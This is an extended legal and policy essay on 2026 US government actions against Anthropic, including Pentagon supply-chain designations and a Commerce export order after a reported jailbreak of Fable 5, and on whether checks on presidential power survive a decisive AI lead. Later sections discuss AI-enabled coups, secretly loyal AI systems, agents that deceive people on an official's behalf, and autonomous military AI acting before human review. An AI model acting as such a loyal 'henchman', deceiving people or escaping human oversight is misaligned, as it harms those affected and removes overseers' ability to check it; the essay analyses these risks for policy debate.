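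A Pentagon official denied that any such discussions took place and said "no such proposal was made" by Hegseth, Feinberg or the under secretary. Huang got the job back. Trump had asked Vice President Vance to work with the board, and Vance helped assure the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat. There is no public evidence that the directors knew of any plan to use the act, so any such plan may have had no effect on their decision.

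If the report is accurate, this threat would have been harder to challenge than the one against Anthropic. Nvidia makes chips the military needs, so an order for them would look like a normal use of Title I. Nvidia would have had to prove that the real purpose was to influence its choice of chief executive. Anthropic could prove retaliation to Lin largely because Trump and Hegseth had posted their reasons online.

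### Pressure before a court rules

Trump's order took effect across much of the government long before any judge reviewed it. Within hours, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, said it was suspending Anthropic's models. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company "ASAP". Lin's injunction came 27 days after the order.

More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no role in the dispute. Several law firms warned clients about dealing with Anthropic. Some of this was a response to Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, which his lawyers later admitted had no basis in any statute.

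Contractors have little reason to wait for a judge before obeying such an order. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. A company that lost business this way would struggle to prove why. Even the narrower ban that the D.C. Circuit upheld is unclear in scope. For example, it might cover personnel software that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a Pentagon contract. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

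The government had other ways to pressure Anthropic. In June, it briefly restricted two of the company's newest models through export controls, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

Anthropic still did not accept the Pentagon's terms. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since its exclusion, and the government cited its growing revenue as evidence that the designation had done little harm. Lin answered that the growth came after she had blocked the orders. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

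Anthropic was also unusually well placed to resist. It had many civilian customers, and by April officials at the White House were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defense. Many defense contractors have neither advantage. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A small company that sold mainly to the Pentagon could have run out of money in the almost seven months between Hegseth signing the designations and the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

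## Export controls and government approval of AI models, 2018 to 2026

The export controls that affected Anthropic in June 2026 came from a different body of law than the Pentagon's supply-chain designations, one under which Congress had left the executive much more freedom. Congress first let the president control exports of military equipment in 1940, and added civilian goods in 1942. After the war it kept renewing the power for limited periods, much as it does with the Defense Production Act. The last of these temporary statutes, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired for good in 2001. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that the executive kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking IEEPA. An expiry date restrains a president only if no other law grants the same powers, and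 IEEPA granted most of them.

After 17 years in which presidents relied on emergency declarations to control exports, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control them without declaring an emergency. Because the act has no expiry date, Congress no longer has a renewal to bargain over.

The act is also largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, under section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code. Commerce generally does not have to ask for public comment before it imposes a control, and a company cannot sue on the usual ground that an agency's decision was arbitrary. The company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went entirely outside the statute, but courts seldom accept the second argument. The 1979 act had the same exemption, and Congress kept it in the new law even though the Administrative Conference of the United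 States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, had called it unnecessary in 1991 and urged Congress to repeal it.

### Deemed exports and is-informed letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules also cover some transfers within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague there, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents or naturalized citizens, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. The rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the version that a computer runs).

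When BIS wants to control something new, it usually publishes a rule, but it can instead send a company an is-informed letter. The letter privately tells the company that it needs a license for certain exports, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

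A letter is useful for its original purpose, because a public proposal would give a suspect buyer months to stock up. But it also lets the government regulate one company without telling its competitors, its customers or the public what the rule is.

### Earlier controls on AI

Before 2026, the government's foreign-trade powers over AI mostly concerned chips, money and copies of models. In August 2023, President Biden declared an emergency under IEEPA over China's progress in sensitive technologies. He directed the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies, and to require notice of others. His October 2023 order on AI, which also created the reporting requirement for developers, used an older IEEPA emergency over hacking to direct Commerce to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

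In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department used export law to control the weights of the most advanced models. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of a model. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "stifled American innovation". None of these measures stopped foreign customers from using American chatbots.

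### A voluntary program

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary program. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Their developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other "trusted partners", which officials would help choose.

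Section 3(c) stated that nothing in that section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Legally, this limited only what section 3 itself authorized, although many people read it as a promise. Another clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law, and a third barred anyone from suing to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against a model ten days later without violating the order.

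### The June 12 letter

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal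 evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the controls were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have fixed the problem.

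Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that night, including American customers, although the order formally concerned foreigners. For any company that serves the public online and cannot verify citizenship, an export control on access would be close to a domestic ban.

### Partial release and withdrawal

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

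On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", named in an attached list, use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On June 30 he withdrew all of the June 12 controls, and Fable 5, which had remained unavailable, returned the next day.

The withdrawal came with terms. Lutnick's letter, as described in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), said that Anthropic had agreed to:

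- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) pointed out that the earlier letter had also mentioned, but not explained, a commitment to work with the government on "releases". Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to important new models and to set aside computing power for government testing.

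Much of this was sensible, and some of it continued work Anthropic was already doing. But the agreement extends to future models, while the June 12 order covered only two. The government gained a continuing role in Anthropic's releases in return for lifting an order that no court had reviewed.

### Two authorities and a worldwide order

Lutnick cited two sources of power. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), requires Commerce to control "emerging and foundational" technologies. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which seems to describe the letter. But the clause applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires an interagency process and a public comment period. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove this requirement, because the export statute itself imposes it.

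Kessler testified that the Anthropic controls did not go through interagency review and did not have to. The government could argue that an interim control is meant for the time before the process finishes, but the wording suggests otherwise, unless agencies had already identified this kind of model as an emerging technology. In their June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick on what basis he had skipped the process.

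Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control anything that IEEPA exempts, including informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the export rules lack this limit, which is true in general but not of controls under section 4817. Judges relied on the exemption for informational materials to block the TikTok ban, and a customer could argue that it protects the text Fable 5 writes. No court has decided whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

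The second authority was BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (15 CFR 744.22), which lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services. The rule concerns ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. BIS also reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so a Toronto hospital seeking a license would have faced a standard written for military intelligence services such as Russia's.

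The best defense of this breadth is that spies can hide their identities. A Chinese officer could open an account through a company in Canada, so a control limited to ten countries would be easy to evade online. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the risk had a factual basis but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The evasion problem is a good reason for Congress to write a broader power, but it does not make "specific exports" mean all exports.

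### Is using a model an export?

Both authorities apply only if there is an export. When a customer uses Fable 5, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, while the weights stay on the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote access to software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access, evidently because it thought the law had a gap.

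The government has two ways around this. One is to point to distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But a skilled person can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Harvard Law Review questions why the possibility of copying should count for models but not for object code.

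The other argument treats the model's answers as the export. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic illegal, wrote that the export framework was at least plausible on its face. He added that a ban on all foreign access would make sense under this theory only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. Most of what Fable 5 produced, such as letters and spreadsheets, had nothing to do with controlled items.

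The rules also exempt published software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defense for Anthropic. Mythos 5 probably does not qualify, since the company gave it only to selected partners. Fable 5 was open to the public, but the exemption fits it poorly too, because customers never received a copy they could pass on. The same reasoning weakens the government's case, because if letting the public use a model does not count as publishing it, letting a foreigner use it can hardly count as exporting it.

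The order had a firm legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights directly, but it probably exceeded the law in covering ordinary customers. IEEPA would not have been a better basis, because its exemption for informational materials applies directly and the 2019 emergency over communications technology targeted imports.

The only court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, but only three justices relied on it in the tariff case, so the arguments about the wording of the export laws look stronger. The government withdrew the controls a week after the suit began, which probably left the judge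 little to decide, and no ruling is publicly known. The controls had lasted 18 days, less than the 27 days it took to get Judge Lin's first injunction against the Pentagon.

### The security case

The administration had grounds for concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with added safeguards, so an effective jailbreak could have given foreign intelligence services a powerful weapon. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Kessler denied that the decision came from a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

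Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could get from a Chinese model.

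These are the company's own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake, but the Commerce Department has published nothing to contradict them. Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses such risks, and Anthropic says researchers there found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, an open-ended worldwide ban was out of proportion to the problem. A pause of a few days while officials checked Amazon's report would have been much easier to defend.

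Some critics suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth celebrated it online, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability. But officials soon asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, which a grudge against Anthropic alone would not explain. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a harsh critique from the liberal Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Biden's rule on model weights supports this, though his officials published their rule and did not single out one company. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI laboratories whenever somebody finds a flaw.

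### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos 5's trusted partners regained access to it, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said officials had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government toward a general release as fast as it could. By July 8 the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch.

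OpenAI could have refused, since it had received no order and faced no announced penalty, but it had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. S&P Global reported that Kessler replied that developers had now seen that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if they stay out of the voluntary program.

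Agencies reportedly finished the framework for Executive Order 14409 in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration can reply that the program is voluntary and that no statute or rule requires approval. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, had already warned in June that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to other firms' models, even though the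 order set no penalty for staying out.

Conner's description of the effect is fair, because two leading developers delayed or withdrew models until officials were satisfied. But it is too generous in one respect, because a real licensing law tells a company what standard it must meet and lets it appeal a refusal. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no refusal to appeal, and a judge cannot easily strike down a request that a company has accepted.

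Keeping some of the framework secret is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers. That does not justify hiding who qualifies as a trusted partner or how long a review may last. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. If the framework is unpublished, the party denied access might never learn that its rival had the model. Nobody has offered evidence that anything like this has happened.

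### What Congress could write

Even the developers do not oppose all such government power. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute is mostly about procedure, and the proposals differ most clearly from the June order on three points.

| | Disclosure | Time limit | Court review |
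|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 letter | Private, with no reasons given | "Until further notice" | Exempt from the usual review of agencies |
| Rasser's proposal | Written findings, with an unclassified version | Temporary order, with a full written decision within 30 days | Yes |
| Center for American Progress proposal | Mandatory | Temporary | Yes, with a possible override by Congress |

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a new agency to review advanced models before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, such as Amazon's, and could then order a remedy that fits the danger, which for a narrow jailbreak might be only a patch. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The proposal is much better than an open-ended letter, but it depends on the agency being independent. Fixed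 terms for its leaders would protect that independence only if the president could not fire them. The agency would also need far more staff than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30.

By August, members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Other proposals would mainly regulate developers, which would not by itself limit what a president can do to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing.

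The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which puts it further along than most of the other bills. It would also strengthen the government's position the most. It would extend export law to remote access, which would fix the weakest part of the June order's legal basis. Because it would amend the Export Control Reform Act, that law's exemption from ordinary court review would presumably cover the new power too. The Senate could add a deadline and a right to sue before passing it.

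A congressional override would be the weakest of the proposed safeguards. The president could veto it, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto and keep a model off the market. If a restriction instead ended after 30 days unless Congress extended it, the president would need congressional support to keep it in place.

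## Whether the limits would hold against a government with a decisive AI advantage

The June 2026 export order took two models off the market overnight, but the government still depended on Anthropic to build the next one. Presidents depend on many people they do not fully control, including the soldiers who carry out their orders and the members of Congress who approve the funding. A decisive AI advantage would give a president no new legal powers at home. But it could weaken the domestic limits, because AI systems good enough to defeat a foreign power could also do the work of many people a president now has to persuade.

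### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone seizing power illegally has needed many helpers, some of whom might refuse or warn others. AI could replace those helpers. A head of state could deploy military and administrative systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. A decisive lead makes this last case more likely, because if no foreign rival can match a model, probably no domestic opponent can either.

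*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also considers more everyday abuses. It calls an AI agent a "henchman" if it is loyal to the person it serves and obeys the law mainly to keep that person out of trouble. Unlike an AI agent, a human official also has to worry about going to prison or being sued. The paper quotes Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, calling the threat of prosecution for subordinates "a very powerful check".

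The paper's main example is a state prisoner who will lose his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. The warden, angry at him, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. Today the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law does not treat it as a person. He could not sue the pharmacist either, because the agent would have deceived her. In a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he would get nothing. Federal officials are already much harder to sue than state ones, so replacing them with AI would take less away from their victims.

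Soldiers and officials have rarely blocked a president's use of emergency powers by refusing to carry out orders. Soldiers removed Japanese Americans from their homes, and customs officers collected unlawful tariffs for about a year. Officials usually comply when government lawyers tell them an order is legal. They are more likely to refuse a flagrantly illegal order, such as one to keep a defeated president in office. Replacing these people with AI would therefore have changed little in most of the disputes over presidential power since 1917, but it could remove one of the few protections against a coup.

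### Control of the bureaucracy

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that no president has really controlled the executive branch, with its nearly three million employees, whatever the Constitution allows. He thinks existing AI could change that. Officials would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check memos and recommendations across the government against his likely preferences, even on matters as small as individual wetlands permits and food labels. Now and then they would show him a sample of the model's decisions and correct it.

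The government has already used AI on a small scale without needing the developer's consent. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. Meta had no way to refuse, because anyone can download and run Llama.

Voters choose a president partly to direct the agencies, and Rozenshtein accepts that AI could make government faster and less biased. But he worries about losing slow and independent-minded officials, who also get in the way of a president who abuses his power. Some statutes, such as section 303 of the Defense Production Act, call for the president's own judgment, and a court might hold that a model's prediction of his judgment does not count. The president could get around such a ruling by signing whatever the model drafts.

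DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, thinks a presidential model could reshape government records as well as decisions. Those records could help someone challenging the government in court. Judge Lin relied largely on what officials had posted and written when finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. A model that applied the president's wishes to thousands of decisions would leave far more evidence of his motives, but a challenger could use it only if a judge could make the government hand it over.

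### What courts and Congress can find out

Outsiders often learn of abuses from insiders. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) cites the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib as examples. The government will design its AI systems to keep secrets, so by default they will not leak, and officials may give them the most controversial work for that reason. An AI system could also act online without identifying itself, so a politician whose accounts it had hacked might never know whom to sue.

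Lawsuits can reveal facts that nobody leaked, as the Portland case did with the Justice Department's false figures. But in that case, people could explain where the figures came from. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for a harder situation, in which even a system's designers cannot fully explain its conclusions and secrecy rules keep everyone else from examining the system.

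AI could also carry out a military operation before any official had time to review it. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. A US Cyber Command system detects the probe, selects a counterattack in under a second and disables the attacker's air defenses within three minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president is told at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN. The War Powers Resolution gives the president 48 hours to report to Congress, and the president's lawyers could argue, as Obama's did over Libya, that an operation with almost no risk to Americans does not count as "hostilities".

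In this example, the officials who wrote the system's standing instructions, not the president, chose the counterattack, perhaps months earlier. Congress could not review a three-minute operation in time, but it could require the executive to submit those instructions in advance.

### Companies that can say no

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two exclusions mattered because the military was already using Claude, but OpenAI reduced its effect by signing its own contract within a day. If one company had a decisive lead, the government would have no good substitute, so a refusal would be much more powerful. The government would also have a much stronger reason to take control of the company.

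The government has several legal tools for applying pressure, and a court ruling in September strengthened one of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let agencies use the supply-chain law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

A developer also loses most of its leverage once it has delivered a model. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude, and could not shut it off. A government with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could keep using and retraining a model indefinitely. So a company's power to refuse depends on the government wanting the next model. That demand is strong while AI is improving quickly, because models soon become outdated. It would weaken if the government already had a system that no rival could match.

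Companies currently lead in AI, and several compete near the front. That divides power, and a common reply to fears about the presidency is that the lead may stay with companies. But the public doesn't elect the people who run them, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about developers' leaders as well as heads of state. A company with a decisive lead would be a poor safeguard against an overreaching president if it could overreach in the same ways.

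### Money

Congress can restrain a president through inaction only if he needs new money. AI could reduce that need. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system can now do work that once took 2,000. Suppose a surveillance program employs 2,000 analysts at $150,000 each. Its payroll is $300 million a year, which an appropriations committee would notice. With 20 analysts, the payroll would be $3 million. Computing would cost extra, but the program might still be small enough to hide inside a larger one.

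A shortage of staff also limits how harshly the government applies existing law. Congress often sets severe penalties on the assumption that officials will pursue only serious cases. Rozenshtein imagines an immigration system that identifies every visa overstay and issues an enforcement order for each. Such a system would punish far more people than Congress expected, without any new law. The cost of detaining and deporting people would still limit this policy, even though finding them is cheap.

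If the government developed advanced AI itself, Congress's control of funding would limit a president most before the government gained the lead, because Congress would have to pay for the expensive chips and data centers. Congress would have less to bargain with once they were running. Officials would generally have to deposit any money the AI earned in the Treasury and could not spend it without an appropriation, but that rule works only if someone enforces it.

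O'Keefe and colleagues point out that when an economy depends on the work of many citizens, they can make a coup less profitable by refusing to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, strikes would hurt a usurper much less.

### Does law constrain presidents, or does politics?

Legal scholars disagreed about how well these limits work well before AI became a concern. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that the separation of powers James Madison designed no longer restrains presidents much. In a crisis, they argue, Congress and the courts act too late and know too little, so they mostly defer to the executive. Posner and Vermeule think the reform laws of the 1970s largely failed, but they are not alarmed, because they think politics restrains presidents instead. A president needs votes and public support, and he gets less cooperation if people suspect him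 of inventing a threat, so he has reason to earn trust, for example by appointing members of the other party. They add that rich countries with educated populations rarely become dictatorships.

Goldsmith took a more favorable view of law in *Power and Constraint* (2012). In his account, reporters, inspectors general, government lawyers, human rights groups and judges watched presidents after September 11 more closely than any earlier wartime president. Journalists exposed secret CIA prisons, the agency's inspector general investigated its interrogations, and detainees' lawyers won in the Supreme Court. He argues that this pressure changed counterterrorism programs so much that President Obama could keep many of them.

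The past two years support parts of both books. Trump ignored the June 2026 resolution against the Iran war, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, and then his party lost both chambers in November. But he ended the IEEPA tariffs the day the Supreme Court ruled against them, and the National Guard left Chicago, which fits Goldsmith's account better. However, the network of watchers Goldsmith describes has proved easier to damage than he suggested, since Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

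Posner and Vermeule's theory predicts that the statutes would fail to limit a government with a decisive AI lead, but that public opinion would still restrain the president. Goldsmith's theory predicts that abuses would leak and that courts and investigators would force corrections. Both predictions assume that a president needs help from many people, some of whom will object or talk, and AI could make that assumption false. Posner and Vermeule also draw reassurance from national wealth, which would weaken if the wealth no longer came from citizens' work.

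Elections depend on what voters know. Rozenshtein points out that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so a president could use AI to send every citizen a different message about the same scandal. A worried parent might read that an investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbor reads that it violates due process. The president's opponents can use AI too. This year's midterms are good evidence that a president cannot yet persuade voters to overlook an unpopular war, but they are weaker evidence about a president whose AI is far better than his opponents'.

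### How long a ruling takes

The table counts the days from each executive action to the first court ruling against the government, and then to a final ruling.

| Action | First ruling against the government | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | 22 days | 55 days |
| Detention of Yaser Hamdi, late November 2001 | About 200 days | About 940 days |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | 56 days | 324 days |
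| Anthropic designation under section 3252, March 3, 2026 | 23 days | None yet (trial court judgment after 177 days) |
| Anthropic designation under section 4713, March 3, 2026 | None | None yet (upheld after 206 days, rehearing request pending) |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12, 2026 | None | None (withdrawn after 18 days) |

Most of the first rulings in the table changed little, though they look reasonably fast. Appeals courts suspended the steel ruling the same day and the tariff ruling the next day. In June 2002 a judge ordered the government to let Hamdi see a lawyer, but an appeals court reversed that order a month later. Of the four first rulings, only Judge Lin's of March 26 took effect and stayed in effect. For the other three, the final ruling is a better measure of how fast the courts acted.

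AI changes a good deal in the time courts take to decide a case. During the 206 days between the two Anthropic designations and the D.C. Circuit's decision, Anthropic announced Mythos, released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lost both to the export order and got them back. On a test of real programming problems that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, the best score rose from 1.9% in a 2024 paper to 64.6% by March 2025. In October 2025, Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest. It was doing so within about a year. The tariff case took nearly that long from the first worldwide tariff to the final ruling. If progress continues at this speed, a government's AI lead could go from useful to decisive during a single appeal.

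Courts can move faster when they want to. The steel case took only 55 days, partly because the Supreme Court heard it before the appeals court had ruled on the merits, and judges could do the same in a dispute over AI. Delay does less harm when a court can reverse the action, such as the cancellation of a contract, than when the government has already copied a database or disabled an opponent's computers. Even a same-day order can come too late, as it did for the men flown to El Salvador in March 2025.

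### Would the emergencies end once the rivals fell behind?

A decisive AI advantage would probably not stop presidents from using IEEPA, even though the act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Most sanctions emergencies concern targets far weaker than the United States, such as Colombian drug traffickers and the governments of poor countries. American superiority did not end those emergencies, because presidents could keep renewing them.

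A lead in AI can itself become the reason for declaring an emergency. In 2023 President Biden declared one over China's progress in AI and other sensitive technologies, although American companies were ahead. A president with a decisive lead could declare one over any country trying to catch up, or over spies and criminals who might steal the leading model's weights. These dangers would be real, but they would never end, because someone will always want to steal the best model.

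Rozenshtein argues that emergencies used to be rare and temporary, and that AI will make them permanent by giving attackers a lasting advantage. The wars and disasters did end, as he says, but the legal emergencies often continued, as the banking emergency of 1933 did. AI would give presidents better reasons to keep emergencies open, though they have already done so for decades without good reasons.

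A decisive lead might help challengers in one way. Judges and voters accept weak evidence partly because they fear being wrong about a dangerous enemy. A president who boasted that no enemy could threaten the country would find it harder to ask for the same trust. Statutes that require a war, an invasion or a threat of war would be the hardest to invoke, unless judges simply accepted the president's version of the facts.

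### An emergency over AI itself

A president could also declare an emergency to restrain AI. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech changed no law, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes him saying that 81% of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI.

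The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It has been in a Senate committee since September, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control. Trump would probably veto it. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Scripps News, and he argued that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies.

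He has a point about the existing powers, and an emergency declaration would add less to them than one might expect. IEEPA requires a foreign threat. An American company's experiments do not clearly qualify as one, though the theft of its models might. A president could argue that the act applies to a developer's property if foreigners own shares in the company, but the exemption for informational materials might protect what the company's models write. The Defense Production Act lets a president allocate scarce materials, perhaps including chips, without declaring an emergency, and the June export order did not require a declaration either.

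A Cato Institute reply to Sanders concedes that he invoked no legal power but objects to his language. It argues that if politicians call ordinary progress an emergency, people may not believe them about a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack. It also warns that a system of government approval would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst. The first objection is fair, but the second is an argument against the bill, and Congress is the right place to debate that.

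The reply refers to an October piece for the Cato Institute in which Kevin Frazier argued for setting limits before anyone declares an AI emergency. Writing mainly about state governors, he proposed that a declaration should require verifiable findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. Legislatures would also list which powers apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking private property. He noted that Michigan's supreme court and the legislatures of several other states limited governors' powers only after governors had used them in the pandemic, which made the reforms more partisan than they needed to be. The National Emergencies Act does not require such findings, so the proposal would be at least as useful at the federal level.

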